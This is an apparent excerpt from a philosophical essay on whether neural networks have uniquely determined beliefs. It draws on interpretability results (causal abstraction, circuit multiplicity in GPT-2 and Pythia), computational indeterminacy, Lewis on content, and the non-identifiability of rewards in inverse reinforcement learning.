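These examples each use one convenient recoding. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result about what happens when any recoding is allowed. Given any algorithm and any network that satisfy five assumptions, some alignment map makes the network match the algorithm under every interchange intervention. The assumptions are:

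1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could put them in a list, even an endless one. Sentences and digital images qualify.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. For each layer and each possible output, some activations of that layer lead to that output, without a tie.
4. The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, and still leave a unit spare in every layer.
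5. The network performs the task correctly.

Because the algorithm must perform the same task as the network, "any algorithm" in the theorem means any algorithm that produces the same outputs. The theorem does not imply that a chess program is also a calculator.

The construction is easiest to follow on the third of the earlier umbrella networks, which seemed to have no belief in it because its only hidden unit needed both rain and an instruction to come on. Call that unit a, and add a second hidden unit, m = 4 − 2·x1 − x2, which has no connection to the output. All it does is give each input a number:

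| Input | a | m |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rain and instruction | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Rain only | 0 | 2 |
| 3. Instruction only | 0 | 3 |
| 4. Neither | 0 | 4 |

Suppose we want to show that this network runs an algorithm that forms a belief when rain is seen, then takes the umbrella if the belief is on and the instruction is present. The alignment map turns a and m into a belief variable u and a spare variable v in three steps.

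Both variables hold the input's number, so (u, v) is (1, 1) for input 1, (2, 2) for input 2, and so on. The belief counts as on when u is 1 or 2, the two inputs with rain.

Starting with input 3 and copying in the belief variable from input 2 gives the mixed pair (2, 3). No input produces this pair, so the first step did not settle which activations the pair stands for.

We can assign each mixed pair activations that give the right answer. In (2, 3), the belief comes from an input with rain and the rest comes from an input with an instruction, so the algorithm's output is to take the umbrella, and we assign the pair a = 1 and m = 2.3. For (3, 1), the algorithm leaves the umbrella behind, so we assign a = 0 and m = 3.1. For the other ten mixed pairs, a is likewise the algorithm's answer, and m records which two inputs were mixed.

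The interchange intervention accuracy is now 100%, but the wiring has not changed, and no state that depends on rain alone influences the umbrella. The umbrella opens after a swap because whoever made the map looked up the algorithm's answer and set the value of a to match it.

The full proof does this layer by layer, then extends the map to the rest of activation space. The second assumption allows every input to have its own label. The third guarantees a continuous region of activations with the right effect for each mixed state to stand for. Because the inputs are countable, the mixed states are too, so the region always contains unused activations. The fifth assumption covers runs without swaps.

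Without m, the one-unit umbrella network does not satisfy the second of these assumptions, since three of its four inputs leave a at 0. Causal structure therefore still excludes some assignments in networks that discard information early. But many networks seem to discard very little. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind large language models, satisfy the assumption with probability one before training, if weights and activations are exact real numbers. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activations. The third assumption can fail in theory for a language model with a large vocabulary, though they cite evidence that it tends to hold in practice.

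The clause that excluded d′ does not exclude this construction, because an algorithm can include F1 and F2, and the map will supply states that satisfy them. In the example, the belief variable is on exactly when there is rain.

The theorem closely resembles Ketland's, which showed that if the causal words are replaced by variables, a Ramsey sentence is true whenever the behaviour is right and there are enough unobserved things. Here causation is kept but any recoding is allowed, and an algorithm fits whenever the behaviour is right, the network is big enough, and its layers preserve the differences between inputs. Functionalists insisted on real causes to avoid returning to behaviourism, but allowing any choice of states brings back most of that problem.

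### What trained maps could find

The map in the proof is a look-up table too large to write out for a language model, so Sutter and his coauthors also trained alignment maps to see which ones an ordinary learning procedure would find. They used a standard method, *distributed alignment search*, which adjusts the map until swaps in the network produce the algorithm's outputs. They measured accuracy on swaps held out of training.

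The experimenters compared three kinds of map. The identity map does no recoding, so each variable has to be a set of individual units. The linear map rotates activation space, possibly with a reflection, so each variable can be a set of directions. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network, which the experimenters can make more powerful by adding layers or units.

Their main test was the puzzle with two pairs. Each item was a list of four numbers, and a small network with three layers of sixteen units learned to solve the puzzle more than 99% of the time. They tried to align the network with three algorithms. The first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the results. The second works out only whether the left pair matches as an intermediate step. The third copies the first item into an intermediate variable and computes everything else in the last step. Since the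 answer is yes or no, guessing would score about 50%.

With linear maps, the two algorithms that compute matches scored much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggests that the information about the pairs is in the early layers and that the network has already used it by the third. With the non-linear map, these algorithms reached nearly perfect scores in every layer, so the scores no longer supported that conclusion. The most powerful maps also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

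An experiment in an appendix seems more telling than any of these because the right answer was known. A network received six items in three pairs and had to determine whether the items matched within both the first and second pairs, or within both the second and third pairs. One algorithm evaluates these two conditions separately and joins the results with "or". The other checks the second pair once, because both conditions require it to match, and separately checks whether either of the other pairs matches. The experimenters trained a network to hold the first algorithm's intermediate variables in its second layer. With linear maps, the first algorithm scored perfectly in that layer and the second scored about 75%. When they trained a network on the second algorithm instead, the first scored about 65%. With non-linear maps the gap almost vanished in both cases, so a test that allowed free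 recoding could no longer be used to identify which algorithm the experimenters had put in.

The team then tested Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The models had to complete short stories in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the story named the giver first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other name. Of the four sizes tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task.

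| Model | Solves the task? | Alignment with the non-linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, all four sizes | No | Perfect |
| Trained, 31 and 70 million parameters | No | Reduced |
| Trained, 160 and 410 million parameters | Yes | Near-perfect |

The largest model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer non-linear map gave nearly perfect alignment at every stage, even before training began. The scores of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only once it was fully trained. When the experimenters repeated the test on five versions of the largest model with different random starting points, the non-linear map failed on one of them, which they attributed to poor training of the map.

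The random networks cannot do the task, so they don't satisfy the fifth assumption, and the theorem does not predict these results. The results suggest that the map was doing much of the computation. A further test, in which the test stories used different names from the training stories, supports this. The team found no alignment for the random model, but for the trained model the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one still fairly good.

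The copying algorithm was the exception. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, even though the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist. Strictly, the puzzle's inputs are real numbers, so the first assumption fails too. The non-linear map fitted 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but with the usual 1.28 million it never got above 55%, even on the examples it had trained on. The network still contained the information about the first item, but in a form that was hard to recover. The closest pairs of inputs, which agreed about which items matched, were about 250 times closer together in the third layer than they had been at the start. To recover the first item, a map has to separate points that are now almost identical, which it can memorise how to do for a thousand points but apparently not for a million.

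A map can exist without being learnable. An existence proof may use complete information about every input and every effect of every activation, while a learning procedure has limited examples and a map of limited size. Geiger and colleagues' statement that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the interventions is true only for the copying algorithm. The same networks learned the interventions for the other two algorithms almost perfectly.

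Whether a map is learnable matters to researchers, but it doesn't affect whether states satisfy a role definition. A Ramsey sentence is true if there are states with certain causes and effects, even if nobody could find them. The modified sentence is true only if exactly one set of states fits, so a second set makes it false even if the only map that picks it out is a look-up table longer than the network's training data. A functionalist who wants to exclude such states because they are hard to find has to add that restriction to the definition.

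### Allowing only linear maps

An obvious further requirement is a limit on recoding, which most work on causal abstraction already imposes. If the map must be linear, the proof no longer works, because a rotation can't send each mixed state to an arbitrarily chosen point. The experiments also suggest that linear maps better reflect which algorithm a network uses, since their scores fell when the network had a different algorithm built in and rose as Pythia learned its task.

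Sutter and his coauthors share this intuition but say they cannot formally justify it. The limit is legitimate if networks store information along directions, but that is part of what researchers are trying to find out. A linear search will miss any beliefs that are not stored as directions. The evidence on how networks store information was mixed in 2025. Geiger and his coauthors describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store symbols in a plainly non-linear way, but they knew of no pretrained large language model that realized a causal variable non-linearly.

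*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also produce artificial states. In a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects ("the key is", "the keys are"), some direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose we add a neuron that registers whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections. The model behaves exactly as before, and the subject's gender has no effect on the verb. But a linear map can define a variable along a line halfway between the direction for number and the new neuron's direction. Copying that variable from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man then also shifts the activations along the direction for number, and can change "is" to "are". By the intervention test, the model seems to use gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

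Like m in the umbrella example, the idle neuron supplies the information, while another direction supplies the effect and the map connects the two. Real models don't need an added neuron for this, because they often contain directions that separate inputs by a feature the model doesn't use for the output in question. The 2026 team found features joined in this way in two real tasks, subject–verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Restricting the maps to linear ones therefore excludes the look-up tables but still allows some of the artificial states.

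### Implementation without explanation

Another response, which Geiger and his coauthors give in full knowledge of the theorem, is to accept that implementation is easy to achieve. They hold that to explain something causally is to say what would happen if things were different, and they point out that even a bizarre alignment map does this perfectly. An experimenter can use the map to find exactly which changes to the network will have the effects that the algorithm predicts, and to change one variable while leaving the others alone. On this view of causation, nothing is wrong with the artificial implementation. Ruling it out would require a further criterion, such as a metaphysical notion of naturalness or an independent theory of what the states represent.

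They deny that every implementation *explains* very much. Suppose a child solves the puzzle with two pairs, using pictures of shapes and faces. If she works out whether each pair matches and then compares the results, we can expect her to cope when the faces are replaced by arrows pointing up or down. If she uses the method of the second circuit, the one with the idle gate, we have no reason to expect her to cope, even though she implements the same algorithm under a suitable recoding. We would not then want to explain her success by saying that she represents whether the two faces match. They concede that it would be hard to ask for more than a matching map if we only wanted to account for one fixed set of responses by one system at one time. But we nearly always want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training.

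This seems right about explanation, and it fits the finding that the map for the random Pythia model broke down on new names. It is less clear that it helps with belief. Geiger and his coauthors notice one difficulty. A network might run the puzzle algorithm except that it treats one pair of different items as matching. We would naturally say that it misrepresents those two items. But another algorithm, with the mistake written into it, fits the network perfectly, so on a strict reading the network implements that algorithm and has made no mistake. To say that it has made one, we must prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. If the best causal fit always decided which states a network has, it would be hard for a network to have a false belief.

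Lewis's definition also doesn't distinguish between implementing and explaining. It identifies the belief with whatever occupies the role, and an artificial state that explains nothing can still occupy it. A functionalist could amend the definition so that the belief is the occupant in the most explanatory implementation. But on Geiger and his coauthors' account, good explanations depend on the goals and background knowledge of the people who want them, and which state is a network's belief should not depend on those people. The amendment would work only if some fact about the network itself made one implementation explain better than the rest. Geiger and his coauthors suggest that the better implementation uses states "native to how the system works", which would account for its success on new inputs, but they don't say in general what makes a state native.

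## Several simple realizers in one network

Even if we could exclude every artificial state, more than one simple state might still fill the same role. We can see this by adding a layer to the umbrella network. Suppose that b, the unit that copies the rain input, feeds a second unit, b2, which copies b. Suppose also that d, the unit that copies the instruction, feeds d2, which copies d. The output depends only on b2 and d2.

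Rain switches on both b and b2. When the instruction is present, switching off either one closes the umbrella, and switching on either one in dry weather opens it. So both satisfy the folk theory's clauses about the belief, and d and d2 both satisfy its clauses about the desire. That gives four pairs of realizers, and a third layer of copies would give nine. The modified Ramsey sentence requires exactly one pair, so it is false, even though every candidate is a single unit with an obvious function.

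A functionalist could say that b and b2 are two stages of one belief, or that the belief is whichever state acts on the output directly, which would be b2. Either amendment works here, but they identify the belief with different states. Commonsense psychology includes no claims about layers, so it gives no reason to prefer either amendment.

### Exhaustive search in small networks

Nobody designed the copies in a trained network, so we need experiments to find out how often they occur. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on logic gates and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. A network can't compute XOR in one step, but it can compute it from intermediate results, such as whether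 at least one input is on and whether both are.

Researchers who reverse-engineer networks use two broad strategies, and the team tried both:

- **Circuit first.** Find a *circuit*, a part of the network that does the task by itself when everything else is removed. Then work out which logic gate each remaining unit computes. The team tested every possible circuit, and for each one that made no errors they listed every assignment of gates that matched the activations.
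- **Algorithm first.** Start with a formula for XOR and look for units that realize its intermediate steps. The team tried all the ways of matching steps to sets of units, and accepted a mapping as perfect if its interchange intervention accuracy was 100%.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. In the algorithm-first search the team tested only two formulas on this network, but found 159 perfect mappings, with some for each formula. (They counted only "minimal" mappings, which leaves out any that another mapping already covers.)

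None of the 45,543 interpretations depends on an elaborate recoding, because each gate belongs to a single unit and a simple cut-off separates on from off. But a functionalist need not accept all of them as realizers. The paper's appendix lists 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. In the first two, one unit is on when the inputs match, and another is on unless both inputs are on. On the first interpretation, the output is on whenever the matching unit is off. On the second, the other unit must also be on. The two interpretations give the same output for all four inputs. They differ only about what would happen if both units were off, which no input causes. An experimenter could test this by switching both units off, so a role definition that covers what would happen in such cases could exclude one of the interpretations, though the circuit-first search counted both.

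The mappings are better evidence because they passed intervention tests. But the total of 159 covers two algorithms, and Lewis's definition starts from one theory, so the relevant count is the number of mappings that fit a single algorithm. That number averaged 2.84 in the team's standard networks, which have three units in each hidden layer. The XOR network in the appendix is a typical case. If the theory is that the network checks for "at least one input on" and for "not both", only one unit can be the "not both" state, but either of two others can be the "at least one" state. The theory therefore has two realizers, which is far fewer than 45,543, but Lewis's definition allows only one.

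As the team widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks with no valid explanation, and the circuit figures are lower bounds because the team searched only the sparser circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

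Training a network to compute several gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and did not change significantly after that. The team had expected a fall, reasoning that a network with more to do would use its activations more efficiently and rely on a smaller part of its structure for each task.

### From toy networks to language models

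These results show that an explanation can pass the usual tests without being unique, but they don't establish how many explanations a language model has. The number of explanations rose with network size and fell with extra training tasks, and a language model is both very large and trained on a very wide range of tasks. Commonsense psychology also contains far more clauses than a formula for XOR, so fewer states should fit it.

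Méloux and colleagues tested a larger network, a classifier that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. It has two layers of 128 units followed by three layers of three units. They could search only the narrow part at the end, where they found 3,209 perfect circuits. If the front of the network contains at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209, because any of those 3,209 circuits can follow it. They accept that the problem might disappear in language models, but say that anyone who thinks so has to show why.

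Several studies from 2026 looked at language models directly. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for rival circuits that perform the Juana and Kristi task, in which the model has to name the person who did not give something away. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with 96 in common, and each gave the right name every time when all other connections were set to zero. Across 20 such searches, the circuits used 7,382 different connections in total, and only 11 appeared in every circuit.

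The circuits are probably less independent than the small overlap suggests. Removing only the first circuit reduced accuracy to 46%, about chance, even though more than nine-tenths of the second circuit's connections remained. The team also found three connections that reached 86.7% accuracy by themselves. Removing any one of them from the full model had almost no effect, but a search that excluded all three found no good circuit for the whole task. It found good ones only when the team treated the two possible name orders as separate tasks.

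A circuit can also work in isolation without being a realizer. Suppose two units each copy the rain input, and either one, together with the instruction, is enough to open the umbrella. Each unit would pass a test that removed all other information about rain. In the intact network, though, switching off one of them would not close the umbrella, so neither satisfies F3, which says that the umbrella stays behind if the belief is absent. Only the state *at least one of them being on* satisfies it. Such redundancy can leave a role with one slightly complicated realizer and no simple one.

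Different circuits may also be different samples of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that required copying a token from earlier in a sequence. They varied how common the tokens were, and the circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections. But connections found with one set of tokens also helped with the others, and the models' internal states were interchangeable between sets. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected a difference in small models that used separate components for two rules, so the tests were not insensitive to such differences.

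Among larger components, sometimes only one combination is sufficient. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tested attention heads, the components that move information between words, on the same naming task as Chen's team. In each of five models that differed only in their random seed, exactly one of the possible pairs of 144 heads was sufficient. No pair was sufficient in GPT-2 itself, which needed three heads. With a different threshold for success, some of the five models needed three as well.

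Results for individual neurons are more mixed. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three small models two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. For each question he chose 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with values from the first step alone, which often changed the preferred answer, for example from "Scar" to "Simba". He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so. This was much less common when the model had been confident, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the results. Being able to change an answer is also a much weaker condition than filling the role of a belief.

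### Symmetric roles

Some theories cannot have a unique realizer in any network. One example is F3 by itself, which b and d satisfy in either order.

A theory T[P, Q] is symmetric if exchanging P and Q never affects whether it is true. If (b, d) satisfies a symmetric theory, then so does (d, b). If only one pair satisfies the theory, these must be the same pair, so b and d must be the same state. A symmetric theory therefore cannot uniquely assign two different states to P and Q. Restricting the candidates to simple states does not help, because both assignments use the same two states.

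The same problem arises in mathematics with the square roots of −1. Any equation with real coefficients that is true of i is also true of −i, so no set of such equations can single out i.

A single asymmetric clause, such as F1's link between rain and the belief, removes the problem. Commonsense psychology contains many such clauses, so it is unlikely to be symmetric between belief and desire. Two beliefs are harder to tell apart than a belief and a desire. In the puzzle with two pairs of items, believing that the left pair matches and believing that the right pair matches affect the answer in the same way, so only their causes distinguish them. Beliefs further from perception may have fewer causes that a theory can mention.

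### AND under one labelling, OR under another

A related problem arises for a single electronic component. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, trace it back to the engineer Ralph Slutz in about 1950. Their example is a gate whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. What it computes seems to depend on which voltage we count as "true":

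| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | High is true | Low is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | F, F → F | T, T → T |
| low | high | low | F, T → F | T, F → T |
| high | low | low | T, F → F | F, T → T |
| high | high | high | T, T → T | F, F → F |
| | | | **AND** | **OR** |

Some functions stay the same when the labels are swapped. A NOT gate still computes NOT, and so does any circuit built only from NOT gates that reverses its input. The problem also extends beyond true and false. A slide rule adds lengths, but its user reads the result as a product because the markings are logarithmic.

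Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, separate this problem from the problem of how to group physical states. They describe a device with low, middle and high voltages. Its output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and middle in all other cases. If only high counts as "on", the device computes XOR. If middle and high both count as "on", it computes OR. Swapping labels can't turn XOR into OR, so the two descriptions must group the voltages differently. For a theory of belief, how we group states bears on which state is the belief, and the labels we then choose bear on what that state means.

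Philosophers disagree about what determines whether a gate computes AND or OR. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Oron Shagrir imagines two ways of connecting the same gate to two pressure sensors and a robot arm. In the first, high voltages signal pressure and move the arm, so pressure on either sensor is enough. In the second, low voltages signal pressure and move the arm, so it moves only if there is pressure on both. OR explains the arm's behaviour in the first arrangement, and AND explains it in the second. Since the gate is the same, Shagrir concludes that something outside it determines which function it computes, and he thinks this is what the voltages represent. Frances Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the outside facts are ordinary causal facts about how voltages affect the arm's behaviour, and that once we specify them, nothing is left indeterminate.

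Egan's answer is enough for a role definition like Lewis's, because the definition's O-terms already connect the system to its surroundings. In the umbrella network, F1 rules out identifying the belief that it is raining with b's being *off*, because rain switches b on. If we swap every label and also reverse every content, we get the claim that the umbrella stays behind when there is no rain or no instruction. This restates the claim that the network takes the umbrella when there is rain and an instruction, so it isn't a rival theory.

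One proposal is to identify what a gate computes by its actual voltages, but Fresco and colleagues object that two AND gates with different voltage ranges would then compute different functions. In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, Fresco, Artiga and Wolf instead appeal, where necessary, to the functions a system has in its wider environment. Chalmers accepts that some systems perform more than one computation. This is easier to accept for computation than for belief, because a gate can compute both AND and OR without contradiction, but one belief cannot be identical with two different states.

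### Reassigning, reordering and rotating

People sometimes use "permutation" loosely for three different operations on a network, and they do not have the same bearing on uniqueness.

Reassigning roles, for example by exchanging b and d, changes which of the network's states we count as the belief and which as the desire, but leaves the network itself unchanged. If the definition is true under both assignments, it has two realizers in one network and so does not pick out unique belief and desire states.

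Reordering hidden units produces another network with the same behaviour. If we swap the positions of b and d and move each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it, the next layer receives the same numbers in a different order and gives the same result. A layer of sixteen units has about 21 trillion possible orders. But a role definition does not mention positions, so in each of these networks the belief is still the unit that copies the rain input. Reordering matters when comparing two training runs, because unit 5 in one run need not correspond to unit 5 in the other.

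The one exception is a pair of units with identical incoming and outgoing weights. Exchanging them leaves the network unchanged, and they have the same causes and effects, so a definition in terms of causes and effects is true of both or neither. Exact duplicates should be rare in trained networks, because training normally starts from random weights.

Rotating activation space changes the axes we use to describe a layer. In the network with mixed units, we can describe the activations by h1 and h2 or by b and d, and both describe the same network in the same condition. Whether the choice of axes matters depends on which states we allow as candidates. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of the field, defines a network's features as directions in activation space, and on that definition the candidates are the same whichever axes we choose. If only single units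 can be candidates, the axes matter, because neither h1 nor h2 is the belief.

We can also rotate a layer's activations and compensate by adjusting the weights applied to them. Like reordering, this gives another network with the same behaviour, but neither creates a second realizer. Chen and colleagues found circuits in GPT-2 that distribute their connections differently across the layers of a single, unchanged model, so rotation doesn't explain those circuits. Searching through different rotations may reveal two directions that both fill the role of the belief, but both were already in the network.

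## Exchanging contents without changing behaviour

Even if exactly one set of states in a system fills the roles of belief and desire, we would still need to know what those beliefs and desires are about. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) argued that causes and behaviour do not settle this. According to Lewis, even if we knew every fact about the causal roles of a subject's states, we could exchange the contents of some of them without changing any of those roles.

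### What it takes for contents to fit

An interpretation assigns contents to a subject's states. Lewis first requires that these contents match each state's causes and effects, and he calls the rules for this *principles of fit*. An intention to raise one's hand should typically make the hand go up, and beliefs and desires that make raising it a good idea should typically cause that intention. If round things before the eyes typically cause some state, that state is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round, and its usual effect should count as adding the belief that something round is there. These rules exclude many interpretations, such as one that treats the state that makes a hand go up as an intention to kick.

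To show what the principles leave open, Lewis uses a simplified model of a rational subject. Take Ann, who is deciding whether to give a courier some money for medicine at a clinic abroad. Whatever she decides, she will never hear what became of the money. The model needs five definitions, the first two of which use *possible worlds*, complete ways that things might be:

- **C** gives each possible world a probability. It represents Ann's dispositions to form beliefs, before any evidence comes in.
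- **V** gives each world a number for how desirable it is by Ann's basic values.
- **Conditioning** is how evidence changes her beliefs. When Ann receives evidence E, every world in which she would not have received it drops to zero, and the rest grow in proportion until they add up to 1. For the worlds that remain, C(w given E) = C(w) / C(E).
- The **desirability** of behaviour B after evidence E is the average of V over the worlds where she has that evidence and behaves that way, weighted by probability:

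D(B, E) = sum of C(w) × V(w) / sum of C(w)

- C and V **fit** Ann if, whatever evidence she might receive, it would put her in a state that causes behaviour at least as desirable, by this measure, as any alternative.

The last definition covers everything Ann would do in any circumstances, including those that never arise. An interpreter would therefore have to know far more about her than anyone could observe to tell whether C and V fit.

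### The swap

Call two worlds *equivalent* if Ann receives the same evidence and behaves in the same way in both. Choose any two equivalent worlds, and give each one the other's values of both C and V. The new interpretation fits Ann exactly if the old one did:

1. For any E and B, the worlds where Ann has evidence E and does B include both of the chosen worlds or neither, because the two worlds agree about her evidence and behaviour.
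2. If they include neither, the swap changes nothing in the formula for D(B, E). If they include both, each sum contains the same terms as before in a different order.
3. So every D(B, E) stays the same. Every kind of behaviour keeps its place in the ranking after every possible course of evidence, and the two interpretations recommend the same behaviour throughout.

In Ann's case, the medicine reaches the clinic in world 1, and the courier steals the money in world 2. She hands over the money in both worlds, and everything she ever sees or hears is the same.

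| | C before | V before | C × V | C after | V after | C × V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1: medicine arrives | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 0.1 | −10 | −1 |
| World 2: courier steals the money | 0.1 | −10 | −1 | 0.6 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 0.7 | | 5 | 0.7 | | 5 |

The desirability of handing over the money is 5 / 0.7, or about 7.14, both before and after the swap. If the worlds where she keeps the money have the remaining 0.3 probability and an average value of 2, handing it over is the better choice under both interpretations. Under the first, she wants the medicine to arrive and is about 86% confident that it will if she gives the courier the money, while under the second, she wants him to steal the money and is equally confident that he will.

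We have to make the two changes together. If we exchanged only the probabilities, the average would be −7.14 and Ann should keep her money. We don't notice the mistake about her beliefs because a mistake about her desires compensates for it.

Swaps are not the only way to preserve fit. Fit depends only on the total probability and the average value within each class of equivalent worlds, so we could instead give world 1 a probability of 0.5 and a value of 10, and world 2 a probability of 0.2 and a value of 0. The totals are again 0.7 and 5, but on this interpretation Ann thinks a theft is twice as likely as she did on the original one, and minds it much less.

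Asking Ann what she hopes for would not help, because her answer would be more behaviour, equally rational under both interpretations. If she could later check with the clinic, her evidence would differ between the two worlds, and they would no longer be equivalent. The swap therefore preserves her beliefs about what she will observe and do, but affects her beliefs about everything else, which includes most of the universe. Lewis points out that any ordinary world is equivalent to worlds where everything the subject never observes is horrible, or breaks every pattern she has come to expect.

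Elliott adds that a full principle of fit should connect successive states. If evidence E turns one state into another, conditioning the first state's interpretation on E should give the second state's interpretation. The swap also meets this requirement, because any evidence either eliminates both worlds or scales up their probabilities by the same factor.

Lewis called his simplifications "dire". The model leaves out intentions, changes in basic values, limits on logical ability, the causal side of acting for a reason, and beliefs about oneself as oneself. He conjectured, but did not prove, that restoring them would still leave room for perverse interpretations that fit. One restoration, replacing evidential decision theory with causal decision theory, is easy to check. The formula for D is evidential, so it scores an act by how good the world probably is if one performs it. Lewis preferred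 the causal theory, which scores an act by what it would bring about, though Elliott thinks the difference should not much matter here. The single swap can fail under the causal rule because it makes Ann more confident that the courier is a thief, which may affect how she rates keeping the money. But every act keeps its original score if we exchange *all* the worlds with an honest courier for matching worlds with a thief, including those where she keeps the money.

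### Principles of humanity

Lewis adds *principles of humanity* to exclude the thief-loving Ann. They favour attitudes, including false beliefs, that we would consider reasonable for someone who has lived the subject's life. If people have deceived Ann all her life, the principles call for interpreting her as mistaken.

Elliott finds three kinds of these principles in Lewis's writings. The first limits what a subject can want for its own sake. Tastes differ, but a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. The second limits which hypotheses a subject can find plausible before seeing any evidence, and so how she learns from experience. The third uses naturalness to exclude gerrymandered contents. The first two are enough to rule out the exchanged contents in Ann's case. If her experience of couriers has been good, it would be unreasonable for her to expect a theft, and wanting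 strangers to go without medicine, for no further reason, is almost as unintelligible as craving the mud. The third doesn't rule them out, since theft is no more artificial a content than delivery.

These are presumptions, and fit can override them. If Ann would pay extra for a courier with a criminal record, the kind interpretation no longer fits her. Elliott says they mainly serve to break ties between interpretations that fit equally well.

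In a postscript in *Philosophical Papers* (1983), Lewis allowed that several schemes of interpretation might tie for best and still conflict, in which case the subject's attitudes are indeterminate where the schemes disagree. He also held that the best scheme is the one that works best for the subject's whole kind. If a pocket calculator has a defect that changes the role of one internal state, we still interpret that state as storing the number it stores in other calculators of the same model. He admitted that it may be unclear which kind is relevant.

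Both points make the principles harder to apply to neural networks. A language model might belong with exact copies of itself, with other models trained on the same text, or with all networks of the same design. It is also unclear what a system that has only ever predicted words could reasonably want. A basic desire for accurate prediction would seem bizarre in a person, but that is weak evidence that a network lacks it. The principles of humanity summarise what people presume about one another, so anyone who applies them to a network assumes that it resembles a person in the very respects under investigation.

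### Reversing the reward and the planner

Machine learning researchers face a similar problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where they try to infer an agent's *reward function* from its behaviour. A reward function gives each action in each situation a score. Researchers do this partly to find out what people want, so that machines can pursue it. Most methods assume that people choose the best action, perhaps with some random error. But people also make systematic mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether preferences can still be inferred without that assumption.

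An agent can be described by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a *policy*, meaning a choice of action for every situation. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward. Another construction reverses a pair. Define the planner −p as the one that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then

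(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

An agent that maximises a reward behaves the same in every situation as one that minimises the negative of that reward, so observing an agent in more situations cannot show which of the two it is.

One might hope that simplicity would favour the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. They then consider three degenerate pairs, all compatible with π:

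| Planner | Reward | The agent, so described |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what it does |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Always does what it likes least |

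The three degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair, because each can be built from it with little extra code. Applying that pair's planner to its reward gives π, which takes only a little more code, and building each degenerate pair from π takes only a little more again. The sensible pair and its reversal differ by two minus signs, so their lengths are almost equal.

The argument assumes a programming language in which these operations are short. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name, and nobody has a general account of which languages are reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that it would have to record every human bias precisely, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate and for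 wine, and that people disagree about which choices are biased. Even if the conjecture is false, we can't use simplicity to choose between the sensible pair and its reversal.

A wrong guess could lead to a large loss. Adapting an earlier result, they show that whatever policy a machine adopts, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy and any reward function. They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what counts as rational or worth wanting, which observation alone cannot supply. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

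Lewis's two sets of principles are assumptions of this sort. His definition of fit requires the subject to do what her beliefs and desires rank highest, so it excludes the agent that always does what it likes least. Only the principles of humanity can exclude the other two. An agent that wants to do exactly what it does is perfectly rational by the definition of fit, and so is an agent that wants nothing, because when everything has the same value, any behaviour ranks at least as high as the alternatives.

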